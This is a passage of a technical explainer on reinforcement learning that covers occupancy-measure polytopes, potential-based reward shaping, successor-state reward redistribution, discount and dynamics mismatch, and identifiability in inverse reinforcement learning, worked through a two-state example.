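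The combinatorial shape does not determine lengths and angles, which depend on the dynamics, the start distribution and the discount. The kite has the combinatorial shape of a square, but two of its sides have length 0.5 and the other two about 1.12. If we change the discount in the two-state example, only the go-go corner moves, and both its coordinates equal 1/(2(1−γ)). At γ = 0.9 this corner is at (5, 5), so the kite is long and thin. As γ approaches 0, the kite approaches a square with sides of length 0.5.

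### How corners merge

Deterministic policies that differ only in states they never visit have the same occupancy measure. They therefore share a corner, and the polytope has fewer corners than there are deterministic policies.

Suppose the two-state process always starts in x. The flow equations now give η(x, stay) = 2 + v − 2u and η(y, stay) = u − 2v. The resulting region is a triangle:

| Policy | Corner (u, v) | Return under R0 |
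|---|---|---|
| stay-stay and stay-go | (0, 0) | 0 |
| go-stay | (1, 0) | 1 |
| go-go | (4/3, 2/3) | 0 |

An agent that stays in x never reaches y, so its action in y does not affect its occupancy measure. The inequality u ≥ 0, which defined one side of the kite, is now redundant because it follows from v ≥ 0 and u ≥ 2v. The polytope is still two-dimensional because other policies reach y.

If the agent starts in y with probability q, stay-stay is at (0, 0) and stay-go is at (0, q), because an agent following stay-go goes from y once if it starts there and never returns. The side between these two corners has length q, which is 1/2 in the original example, and the corners merge as q falls to zero.

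Müller and Montúfar show that each list of permitted actions still yields a face when some policies never visit some states, but different lists can yield the same face. In the triangle, permitting only "stay" in state x gives the corner (0, 0), whatever is permitted in y.

Merged corners also complicate computation. The corner (0, 0) of the triangle is what linear programming calls degenerate, because it has only one positive entry, η(x, stay) = 2, although there are two flow equations. The simplex method may switch between descriptions of such a corner without moving, and it needs an extra rule to avoid cycling through them forever.

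Mifrani and Noll (2025), in *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes*, show how to count the corners when the process ends after a fixed number of decisions. A policy may then choose different actions in the same state at different times, so the relevant unit is a state-time pair. If every policy can reach every such pair, each deterministic policy has its own corner. Otherwise, deterministic policies that differ only at pairs they never reach share a corner, so each such group counts once. To prove that there are no other corners, Mifrani and Noll change the transition probabilities slightly so that every policy reaches every pair, then let the change shrink to zero.

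They also give a simple test, for processes that can start in any state, of whether some policy misses a state at some time. Such a policy exists exactly when, for some state and some time after the first, every state has an action at the previous step that cannot lead to that state. The two-state process meets this condition for y, because neither staying in x nor going from y leads to y.

With two decisions, the two-state process has 4 × 4 = 16 deterministic policies, because there are four choices for each decision. If the first choice is stay-stay or go-go, the agent may be in either state at the second decision, so the four second choices give four different corners. The agent is certain to be in x after stay-go and in y after go-stay, so in each of these cases the four second choices give only two different corners. The total is 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 corners.

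The number of policies that share a corner is the product of the numbers of actions available at the pairs they never reach. Mifrani and Noll count the other policies at a given policy's corner by subtracting 1 from each of these numbers before multiplying. This is correct for one unreached pair but too low for two. Suppose the two-state process has three decisions, and the agent chooses stay-go first and then stays in x. It never reaches y at the second or third decision, so 2 · 2 = 4 policies share the corner. Each policy therefore shares it with three others, but the formula gives 1 · 1 = 1.

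## Potential shaping

Since the return is the dot product η · R, adding a term F to the reward changes a policy's return by η · F. If this number is the same at every point of the occupancy polytope, the policy order does not change. Potential shaping is a recipe for such terms. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and adds

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition from s to s'. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares the potential to a landscape over the states. On each step, the agent earns the discounted height of the state it enters and pays the height of the state it leaves.

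### Bonuses that reward going in circles

Ng and colleagues introduced potential shaping in 1999 and used it to explain failures like the one in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, by Randløv and Alstrøm. The agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, but it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Klassen's slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrate the problem with four positions in a line and a goal at the end. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a step forward and a step back give a total of 2 − 1 = 1. An agent that repeats these two steps long enough can collect more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the line give the same bonus for moving forward but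 also subtract 3 for moving back, so the two steps total −2, as they did originally.

Ng and colleagues suggest using a rough estimate of the reward still to come as the potential. In one of their grid worlds, each step gives a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeds 80% of the time, so they use minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, and the potential rises by a fifth of the estimated total penalty each time the agent picks up a flag.

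### First proof: the terms cancel along a trajectory

Over the first n steps of a trajectory, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. With finitely many states Φ is bounded, and γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers the return of the whole trajectory by Φ(s₀), whatever happens after the start. Skalse and Abate derive the effect on the other quantities from this:

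| Quantity | Value after shaping |
|---|---|
| return of a trajectory | G − Φ(s₀) |
| value of a state | V^π(s) − Φ(s) |
| action value | Q^π(s, a) − Φ(s) |
| advantage | A^π(s, a), unchanged |
| expected return | J(π) − Σ μ(s)Φ(s) |

Potential shaping shifts V^π(s) by an amount that depends on the state but not on the policy. The optimal values V* and Q* shift by the same amount, so every action keeps its slack. Every policy also stays equally far below the optimum, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

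The argument doesn't depend on transition probabilities, so the same potential preserves optimal policies for any dynamics and any start distribution, even for agents that remember their history. Ng and colleagues originally proved this by subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q*, which gives the corresponding equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ as its solution. They also proved a converse, covered in a later section, for designers who don't know the dynamics.

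### Second proof: shaping combines the flow equations

The flow equation for a state s' is

Σₐ η(s', a) − γ Σ η(s, a) P(s' | s, a) = μ(s')

Multiply it by −Φ(s') and add up the equations for all states. Collecting everything that multiplies η(s, a) gives

Σ η(s, a) [γ Σ P(s' | s, a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)] = −Σ μ(s) Φ(s)

The term in square brackets is the average shaping reward for taking action a in state s, so the left-hand side is η · F. The right-hand side is minus the average potential at the start, which does not depend on η. Every occupancy measure therefore has the same dot product with F.

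It follows that (η₁ − η₂) · F = 0 for any two occupancy measures η₁ and η₂, so the shaping term F is perpendicular to every line inside the polytope. Any reward splits into a part parallel to the polytope and a part perpendicular to it. Only the parallel part affects how policies compare, and shaping changes only the perpendicular part. Skalse and Abate therefore remove shaping by projecting the reward onto the directions parallel to the polytope.

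The shaping terms form a linear space because each term depends linearly on its potential. The dimension of this space is |S|, the number of states. Shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ(s), so a nonzero potential changes the value of at least one state, and its shaping term can't be zero.

If the agent can reach every state, the polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1) in a space of |S||A| dimensions, which leaves |S| perpendicular dimensions. When rewards depend only on the state and the action, shaping can therefore change the reward in any direction perpendicular to the polytope.

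### The two-state example

Let Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4. With a discount of 1/2, the shaping rewards are:

- 0 for staying in x;
- 1/2 · 4 − 0 = 2 for going from x to y;
- 1/2 · 4 − 4 = −2 for staying in y;
- 0 − 4 = −4 for going from y to x.

Adding them turns R0 = (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0, 2, −1, −4). The new reward looks like a different task. Staying in y, the only action that R0 rewards, now costs 1, and the only positive reward is for going from x to y. But the returns show that the task is the same:

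| Policy | Return under R0 | Return after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| stay-stay | 1 | −1 |
| stay-go | 0 | −2 |
| go-stay | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| go-go | 0 | −2 |

Every return falls by 2, the average of 0 and 4. In the kite's coordinates, the return changes from 1 + u − 2v to −1 + u − 2v, so the lines of equal return stay in place, each with a value 2 lower. The slacks also stay at 1/2 for staying in x and 3/2 for going from y.

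The bicycle-style bonus of 2 for moving from x to y, with no other change, broke the tie between stay-go and go-go. Shaping gives the same bonus but offsets it later. An agent that moves to y and straight back gains 2 on the first step and loses 4 on the second, and discounting reduces that loss to 2.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Adding the same number c to every reward is potential shaping with the constant potential Φ(s) = −c/(1−γ), because γΦ − Φ = −(1−γ)Φ = c. This raises every return by c/(1−γ). The same increase follows from the polytope, since the entries of every occupancy measure sum to 1/(1−γ). In the two-state example, adding 1 to all four rewards raises every return by 2.

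Adding the same constant to every reward does not change the best policy in a task that never ends, even if it turns positive rewards negative. A designer can give the agent 1 for good steps and 0 for bad ones, or 0 for good steps and −1 for bad ones.

### Shaping and a learner's starting values

Shaping leaves the task unchanged but can alter how fast an agent learns it. Wiewiora's result describes this effect exactly for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated action values. After taking action a in state s, receiving r and arriving in s', the algorithm computes an error

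r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a), with the maximum over actions a' in s'

and adds a fixed fraction of it to Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compares a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts from some table Q₀ with one that receives only the original rewards but starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, their tables change by the same amounts throughout. The proof is by induction. If the accumulated changes have been equal so far, the second learner's table is higher than the first's by Φ(s') for every action in s' and by Φ(s) for action a in s. This difference adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the second learner's error, which is the same amount that the shaping reward adds to the first learner's error. The next change is therefore equal too.

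In the two-state example, suppose Q₀ is zero everywhere and the agent goes from x to y. The first learner's error is 2 + 1/2 · 0 − 0 = 2. The second receives no reward, but its estimates for y start at 4, so its error is 0 + 1/2 · 4 − 0 = 2.

In each state s, the two tables always differ by Φ(s) for every action. Most learning agents choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, so both learners pick each action with the same probability. This holds for agents that always take the action with the highest estimate, occasionally take a random one instead, or use the common softmax rule. Wiewiora concludes that, with a table of discrete states, setting the starting values is simpler than adding shaping rewards. The result also holds for Sarsa, the type of algorithm Randløv and Alstrøm used for the bicycle.

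It also explains why a safe potential can still be a poor one. Starting values that are too low may make the time to find a goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how shaping interacts with the starting values on a 25 × 25 grid, using the optimal values as the potential. When all estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agent failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. Starting at 0 gave fast but unstable learning, and a starting value very close to 0 removed the instability. (The paper prints this value as 0.01, although its explanation calls for a number slightly below zero.)

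Starting values are harder to change in a neural network than in a table. Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts the shaped rewards to suit the network's initial estimates.

With discounting, a step that increases the potential can still earn a negative shaping reward. If Φ(s) is positive, this happens when the increase is less than (1−γ)Φ(s)/γ. For example, with γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 100, the shaping reward is negative for any increase below about 1.01. This doesn't change the optimal policy, but early in training it can discourage moves in the right direction.

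### Shaping as a gradient

The word "potential" comes from physics, where a force field is conservative if the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. *Calculus on MDPs* makes the analogy exact by treating states as points in a network and possible transitions as arrows between them. Ordinary calculus on networks defines the gradient of Φ along an arrow as Φ(s') − Φ(s). Multiplying the first term by γ gives the shaping reward, and the return of a trajectory then corresponds to a line integral, which adds up a field along a path.

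Over a finite number of steps, the total shaping reward depends only on the first state, the last state and the number of steps. In the two-state example, two paths start in y and end in y after two steps. Staying twice earns −2 + 1/2 · (−2) = −3, and going to x and back earns −4 + 1/2 · 2 = −3.

Wiewiora writes that no cycle can yield a net benefit from shaping. With discounting, this is true only relative to other paths. If Φ(y) were −4, the cycle and staying would both earn +3, so the agent would gain from the cycle but have no reason to prefer it to staying.

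The paper defines a reward as conservative if all infinite trajectories from the same state have the same return, and shows that every conservative reward is a shaping term. Let Φ(s) be the negative of the common return from s. The return from s equals the reward for the first transition plus γ times the return from s', so −Φ(s) = R(s, a, s') − γΦ(s'). Rearranging gives R(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

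Skalse and Abate prove a version that requires checking only one start state, provided that every transition appears in some trajectory from that state. If two rewards' returns differ by the same constant on all trajectories from the start state, the rewards differ by potential shaping. To show that the returns also differ by a constant from another state s', they prepend one fixed path from the start state to every trajectory from s'. The path contributes the same amount each time, so the returns from s' must also differ by a constant.

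### Tasks that end

In an episodic task, the trajectory ends at some step T when it reaches a terminal state. The shaping rewards then add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the first term may depend on the policy. Müller and Kudenko therefore require Φ to be zero in every terminal state.

Suppose going from x to y gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while each step of staying in x also gives a reward of 1. At γ = 1/2, an agent that starts in x gets a return of 2 by staying forever and only 1 by going to y, so staying is better. Now add shaping with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 4. The return from going rises to 1 + 2 = 3, because the episode ends before a later step can subtract Φ(y). The return from staying is still 2, so going is now better.

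We can also model the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves, as *Calculus on MDPs* does. If shaping continues there, the agent loses 2 on every later step. These losses total 4 when discounted to the time of arrival and 2 when discounted to the start, so the return from going is again 1. A non-zero terminal potential does harm only because the usual implementation stops giving rewards when the episode ends.

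Adding a constant to every reward has the same problem, because it corresponds to using the same potential in all states, including terminal ones. In this task, subtracting 2 from each reward means that staying yields −1 per step, or −2 in total, while going yields −1, so the optimal policy is now to end the episode. Müller and Kudenko note that earlier work on constant reward shifts overlooked this exception.

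The same rule has been applied to episodes that training cuts off after a fixed number of steps. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, the return still includes about 37% of the final state's potential, so the agent has an incentive to end the episode in a state of high potential.

Without discounting, a terminal state's potential need not be zero if every policy eventually reaches that same state, because the potential then adds the same constant to every return. In Klassen's line of four positions, the goal has a potential of 9, which does not change how policies that reach it compare. With discounting, even a single terminal state needs a potential of zero, because its potential is multiplied by γᵀ, which depends on how soon the agent arrives.

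### Infinitely many states

The first proof also relies on γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinking to zero, which can fail if there are infinitely many states and the potential is unbounded. For example, an agent starts at position 0 on an endless line and can stay or step right, with γ = 1/2 and Φ(n) = 2ⁿ. Stepping right from n gives a shaping reward of 1/2 · 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2ⁿ = 0. Staying at 0 gives −1/2 at every step, for a discounted total of −1. If the original reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good before shaping, but after shaping, walking right forever is better than staying at 0.

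A bounded potential is sufficient for shaping to preserve optimal policies, but not necessary. It is enough that the discounted average potential tends to zero under every policy in the comparison. The potential Φ(n) = n is also unbounded, but it meets this condition here because the discount shrinks faster than the position grows.

In *Operator-Theoretic Foundations and Policy Gradient Methods for General MDPs with Unbounded Costs*, Gupta and Mahajan (2026) study the closely related question of when a policy has a finite value even though costs are unbounded. They choose a weight function that may grow with the state and consider only functions whose magnitude is at most a constant multiple of it. They call a policy spectrally stable if repeatedly averaging over next states and discounting shrinks all such functions to zero at a geometric rate. If the potential is one of these functions,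 spectral stability is enough for the cancellation proof. On the endless line with weight 2ⁿ, always stepping right is not spectrally stable, because the weight doubles at each step and the discount halves it, so the discounted weight stays constant.

Gupta and Mahajan also accept some policies for which the discounted cost tends to zero, although other functions may keep growing. This weaker condition does not guarantee that shaping preserves optimal policies, because the potential may grow in states where the cost is zero.

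### Potentials that change during training

The guarantee also assumes a fixed potential, but many current systems revise their shaping rewards as they learn, for instance because their value estimates improve or because states become less novel (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*).

Suppose the system uses potential Φₜ for the whole shaping reward at step t. The reward for entering state sₜ then uses Φₜ₋₁, while the reward for leaving it uses Φₜ. The two terms no longer cancel, and γᵗ[Φₜ₋₁(sₜ) − Φₜ(sₜ)] remains, so the agent gains extra reward by visiting states whose potential is about to fall.

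The remedy is to use the new potential for the state the agent enters, so that the shaping reward is γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s). The terms cancel again, leaving only −Φ₀(s₀). Devlin and Kudenko introduced such time-dependent potentials in 2012, and *Calculus on MDPs* rederives them from its analogy with physics. But Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds. Müller and Kudenko note that changing the starting values can't reproduce the effect of a potential that changes over time.

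### A different discount

The discount in the shaping term must match the one used to evaluate policies. Skalse and Abate give an example with three states, in which the agent can go from s₀ directly to s₂ or pass through s₁ on the way. Let Φ(s₁) = X and let the other potentials be zero. Shaping with discount γ₁ adds γ₁X to the reward for going from s₀ to s₁ and subtracts X from the reward for going on to s₂. Evaluated with γ₁, the two changes cancel. Evaluated with γ₂, they change the value of the detour by

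γ₁X − γ₂X = (γ₁ − γ₂)X

A large enough X, positive or negative, can reverse any choice between the two routes. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1 and the detour gives none. With γ₁ = 0.9, γ₂ = 0.89 and X = 200, the detour gains 2 and becomes the better route.

The same calculation works for any process. The shaping reward for γ₁ equals the shaping reward for γ₂ plus (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'). The first term doesn't change the optimal policies when we evaluate with γ₂. The second is a bonus for arriving in s' that nothing cancels, so it can change them.

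In the two-state example, let Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = X, and suppose the designer shapes with a discount of 0.6 when the true discount is 0.5. The agent then receives an extra 0.1X on each step that ends in y. The discounted number of these steps is 2 for go-stay, 1 for stay-stay and go-go, and 0 for stay-go. Go-stay is the best policy when X is above −5. Between −5 and −10 the best policy is stay-stay, and below −10 it is stay-go, which does the opposite of go-stay in both states. If the designer shapes with 0.51 instead, the best policy changes in the same way at −50 and −100.

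Skalse and Abate turn this into theorems about inferring rewards from behaviour. Suppose the observed behaviour does not change when we shape the reward with discount γ₁. Then for any other discount γ₂, however close to γ₁, two rewards can produce the same behaviour and still have different optimal policies under γ₂. Whatever behaviour we observe, the rewards consistent with it can be as far apart as 1, the maximum on their measure of distance between rewards. The theorems exclude only dynamics in which all actions in a state have the same next-state probabilities. The agent then can't influence where it goes, so it never has to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

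Two further theorems concern a learner that assumes the wrong discount when it interprets a demonstration. Except under the same trivial dynamics, the learner may infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies, whatever discount we later use to evaluate it. Even if the assumed discount is only slightly wrong, the error can still be 0.5 or more on the same scale. These results apply to demonstrators who act optimally and to the two standard models of demonstrators who make mistakes. Skalse and Abate consider them a practical concern because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell which one produced a given policy.

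The theorems describe the worst case over all potentials, however large. For a known potential, the leftover bonus changes a policy's return by at most |γ₁ − γ₂| · max|Φ| / (1 − γ₂). A designer who shapes a reward by hand can therefore keep the potential small enough that a slight mismatch between γ₁ and γ₂ is harmless. Someone who infers a reward from behaviour has no such bound, because the behaviour is the same for every potential and can't be used to determine how large a shaping term the inferred reward contains.

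## Redistributing reward over successor states, and changes in the dynamics

Potential shaping preserves the order of policies under any dynamics. Redistributing reward over successor states in a way that keeps the expected reward the same also preserves the order, but only for one set of transition probabilities. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for reaching them are equivalent to rewards of 3 and −1, since both pairs average 1.

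A successor redistribution is any change to the reward that preserves its average over next states for every state-action pair. It turns R₁ into R₂ if

Σ P(s' | s, a) R₂(s, a, s') = Σ P(s' | s, a) R₁(s, a, s') for every s and a

where both sums run over the next states s'. Skalse and colleagues introduced this family under the name S'-redistribution.

Redistribution leaves every expected return unchanged, because the return depends on the reward only through this average:

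J(π) = Σ η(s, a) [Σ P(s' | s, a) R(s, a, s')]

Since η doesn't depend on the reward, each policy has the same J under R₁ and R₂. The same argument works from any start state, so state and action values don't change either, whereas potential shaping shifts both.

Conversely, a policy's action values determine the average reward for each (s, a), which is Q^π(s, a) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V^π(s') by the definition of the action value. Two rewards therefore give a policy the same action values exactly when they differ by successor redistribution, as Skalse and colleagues prove. Any quantity computed from action values, such as the set of optimal actions, is the same for both rewards.

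Redistribution also includes any change to the reward of an impossible transition, because that reward doesn't enter the average. In the two-state example, these are the only changes it allows, since every action has only one possible next state.

For each state-action pair, the reward has |S| entries, one per next state, and redistribution must satisfy one equation per pair. This leaves |S| − 1 free dimensions per pair, or |S||A|(|S| − 1) in total. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 360 of the reward's 400 dimensions.

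### Is the ambiguity real?

All of these dimensions disappear if the reward depends only on the state and action, because there is then nothing to redistribute. The ambiguity might therefore seem to come from the choice to let the reward also depend on the successor state.

Skalse and colleagues consider the choice of reward format mostly a formality for someone writing down a task. We can always add an auxiliary state that records which transition just occurred, and attach the reward to that state. But the ambiguity remains in another form. Raising the reward in one auxiliary state and lowering it in another, with the average unchanged, is now potential shaping, averaged over next states, with a potential on the auxiliary states.

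Dropping s' is a substantive assumption for anyone inferring a reward from behaviour. A person who repeatedly pays to play a game with even odds might enjoy playing, or might want to win. A reward of 1 for either result fits the first motive, while 3 for a win and −1 for a loss fits the second. The person's decisions to play are the same under both rewards. A state-action reward describes these decisions correctly but can't distinguish the two motives.

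Other evidence can reveal that difference. If we ask the person to compare a win with a loss, they will be indifferent under the first motive but have a clear preference under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between short stretches of behaviour determine the reward of every possible transition, provided that the chance of a mistake depends in a known way on the difference in return. The ambiguity therefore remains for an observer who sees only choices between actions.

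### When the dynamics change

If the probabilities of the two outcomes change from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the reward (1, 1) still averages 1, but (3, −1) now averages 0.9 · 3 − 0.1 = 2.6. Every reward of the form (r, 2 − r) averages 1 under the old probabilities and 0.8r + 0.2 under the new ones, so we can get any average by choosing r. If the probabilities change less, we need larger rewards to get the same average. For example, with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the reward (81, −79) also averages 2.6.

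Skalse and colleagues prove the general version. For any target values assigned to the state-action pairs whose next-state probabilities change, some redistribution under the old dynamics has exactly those values as its averages under the new dynamics. For each pair, the |S| unknown rewards must satisfy two linear equations, one fixing their average under the old dynamics and one setting their average under the new dynamics to the target. The two equations always have a common solution because two different probability distributions both sum to 1 and so can't be multiples of each other.

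This matters when someone learns a reward in a simulation and then uses it in the real world, where the dynamics differ slightly. Skalse and Abate consider any kind of behaviour that stays the same under redistribution, including optimal behaviour and the standard models of imperfect demonstrators. They prove that if the dynamics change in even one state, a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly may have different optimal policies from the true reward. However small the change, the two rewards can also be as far apart as possible under a distance based on how differently they rank policies.

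Redistribution over successor states has no size limit. Suppose the next-state probabilities change for a state-action pair (s, a), and let w be a reward term on transitions from (s, a) that averages 0 under the old dynamics and 1 under the new. Adding a large multiple of w to the reward makes the return under the new dynamics depend almost entirely on how often the agent takes a in s. Subtracting the same multiple reverses the ranking of policies, yet both rewards fit the behaviour observed under the old dynamics equally well.

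A related theorem shows that if a learner assumes slightly wrong dynamics when it interprets a demonstration, the error in the reward it infers can be at least half the maximum possible error, whichever dynamics we later use to evaluate that reward.

These are worst cases over rewards of any size. Suppose two reward functions take values between −1 and 1 and have the same average when two successor states are equally likely. If the probabilities become 0.51 and 0.49, their averages can differ by at most 0.04. A justified limit on the size of rewards therefore gives a learner some protection, in absolute terms, against small changes in the dynamics.

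### The slippery grid

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a square grid where an agent leaving on one side reappears on the opposite side. The agent can move up, down, left or right. On a slippery grid, an attempt to move right takes it right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other actions slip in the same way. On an exact grid, every move succeeds.

Their two rewards depend only on where the agent lands relative to where it was. The following numbers produce the effect they describe:

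| Landing square | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | −1 |
| up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| up or down | 0 | 0 |
| up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right gives an average reward of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B, the same as under A. Both rewards also average −1 for trying to move left and 0 for trying to move up or down, so they are successor redistributions of each other, and an agent behaves identically under both. On the exact grid, the agent never lands on a diagonal square, so it moves right under A and left under B.

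The reversal can happen even when moves sometimes slip. If each diagonal slip has probability q, moving right averages 1 under A and 6q − 1 under B, so B favours moving left when q is below 1/6. With larger rewards in B, the reversal happens closer to the original dynamics. If B instead gives −101 for landing to the right and 52 for either diagonal on that side, with the signs reversed on the left, moving right still averages 1 at q = 1/3. At q = 0.33 it averages −0.02, and the agent prefers to move left.

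### State-action rewards are not immune

The theorem that allows any target value needs rewards that depend on the next state, as Skalse and colleagues point out. But dropping s' doesn't make it safe to reuse a reward under new dynamics, because shaping then depends on the dynamics. A state-action reward can't include γΦ(s') itself, only its average:

F(s, a) = γ Σ P(s' | s, a) Φ(s') − Φ(s)

The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* give this form. It preserves the policy order under P, but other dynamics would require a different average.

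In the two-state example, let Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = −1000. Shaping turns R0 = (0, 0, 1, 0) into (0, −500, 501, 1000), and go-stay is still the best policy. Now suppose going fails 1% of the time and leaves the agent where it is, while each action's reward stays fixed. Staying in y forever is worth 1002. Trying to leave y until the move succeeds, then staying in x, is worth 1000/0.995, or about 1005. From x, trying to go gives a reward of −500 and leads to later rewards worth only about 497.5, so staying is better. The best policy is now stay-go, the opposite of go-stay in both states. Under R0 with the same failures, go-stay would still be best.

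If the shaping reward depended on the state the agent reached, a failed attempt would earn a different amount and the order would be preserved. So next-state rewards let potential shaping carry over to new dynamics, but they also allow reward to be redistributed over successor states, and that change does not carry over.

### The converse: which additions are safe under unknown dynamics

Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that potential shaping is the only kind of additive term that is safe when the designer knows nothing about the dynamics or the original reward. If F does not have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), there are some dynamics and some reward for which adding F changes the optimal policies. A short proof uses processes in which the agent makes only one meaningful choice:

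1. Suppose F depends on the action, so that F(s, a, s') differs from F(s, b, s'). Choose dynamics in which a and b both lead from s to s' and the agent then remains in s' for ever. With an original reward of zero, both actions are optimal. After adding F, one earns more than the other.
2. Otherwise F depends only on s and s'. Potential shaping gives −(1−γ)Φ(s) for remaining in s, so the only candidate for the potential is Φ(s) = −F(s, s)/(1−γ). If F is not the shaping term for this potential, then F(s, s') ≠ γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some pair of different states.
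3. Choose dynamics in which an agent in s can either remain there for ever or move to s' and remain there for ever. Remaining in s earns −Φ(s) in total from F, and moving earns F(s, s') − γΦ(s'). By step 2 these totals differ, so F makes one of two equally good options better.

If the original reward slightly favors the option that gets no bonus, adding the bonus can strictly reverse which option is better. A bonus of 2 for moving from x to y left go-stay optimal under R0. But suppose that the agent starts in x, can never leave y, and earns 1/2 for each step it stays in x. Without the bonus, staying is worth 1 and going is worth 0. With the bonus, going is worth 2 and becomes the best choice.

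The theorem doesn't show that F must be potential-based to preserve optimal policies in one fixed process, because the dynamics under which a particular F changes the optimal policy may not be the ones the agent faces. If an action leads to two states with equal probability, adding 2 to the reward for reaching one and subtracting 2 for the other leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. This preserves the optimal policies in that process, although it is usually not potential shaping. If the original reward is known, still more changes preserve the optimal policies, as the bonus under R0 shows. The abstract by Ng and colleagues includes the proviso "unless further assumptions are made" about the process, and Bahrpeyma restates the theorem with a similar condition.

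Knowing which transitions are possible may not be enough to redistribute reward safely. The original proof allows every transition between states, but a designer often knows that some are impossible. For instance, a designer may not know where the walls are in a grid but still know that the agent can't jump across it. *Calculus on MDPs* proves that potential shaping remains the only safe addition if, for any two states that could follow a state s, one action could lead to the first and a different action to the second. Some dynamics consistent with the designer's knowledge then let the agent choose between the two states, so an F that isn't potential shaping can change the optimal policy. Under this condition, the designer also needs to know the transition probabilities to redistribute reward safely.

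### Rewards that agree under all dynamics

The 1999 converse concerns a term that must be safe for every original reward. We can also ask when two particular rewards rank policies the same way under all dynamics. For a single process, Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards have the same policy order exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and successor redistribution. Only redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so we might expect rewards that agree under all dynamics to differ only by shaping and scaling.

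A counterexample from Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper fits into the two-state example. Let two rewards be zero except when the agent chooses to stay in y. One gives 1 if the agent remains in y and 1/2 if it ends up in x, and the other swaps these values. Under any dynamics, the expected value of each reward when the agent chooses to stay in y is between 1/2 and 1. Each return is therefore a positive multiple of η(y, stay), so the two rewards rank all policies the same way. But no combination of shaping and scaling turns one reward into the other.

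Skalse and Abate also study a stricter requirement, that two rewards must rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state the same way, including distributions that no policy can produce. Only shaping and scaling meet this requirement. Any trajectory is as good as some lottery between the best trajectory and the worst, and the odds of that lottery must be the same under both rewards. One return is therefore a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, which corresponds to scaling and shaping. They leave open the exact condition for agreement under all dynamics.

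We can show that the exceptions are narrow. The counterexample works because all the reward comes from one state-action pair. Suppose instead that, under some dynamics P, R₁ still gives different returns to at least two policies after we forbid any one action in any one state. Suppose also that every state has at least two actions and a positive start probability. If R₂ has the same policy order as R₁ under all dynamics, the two rewards then differ only by shaping and scaling:

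1. Under P, the theorem for a single process gives a scale c and a potential Φ such that R₂ and cR₁ + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) have the same average for every state-action pair.
2. Change the next-state probabilities of one pair (s, a). The theorem gives a scale and a potential for the new dynamics, and these must also satisfy the unchanged equations for all other pairs.
3. If the scale had changed, subtracting the old equations from the new would show that R₁ is, on average, a shaping term for all other pairs. All policies that avoid a in s would then have the same return, contrary to the assumption. So the scale is the same, and the change in potential gives a shaping term that averages zero for all other pairs. Since every state still has another action, this change must be zero.
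4. So c and Φ stay the same whatever the next-state probabilities of (s, a). Choosing dynamics in which a always leads from s to a particular s' gives R₂(s, a, s') = cR₁(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s). The same argument works for every other pair.

In the two-state example, a reward of 1 for staying in either state meets the condition, but R0 doesn't, because an agent forbidden to stay in y gets no reward under R0.

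### Observing behaviour in several environments

Since different dynamics separate rewards that look identical in one process, an observer can learn more by watching the same agent in two environments. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch analyse this in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) for state-action rewards and agents that maximise return plus a bonus for randomising. Such an agent takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. If α is the weight of the bonus and V is the agent's optimal value including the bonus, then

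R(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s' | s, a) V(s')

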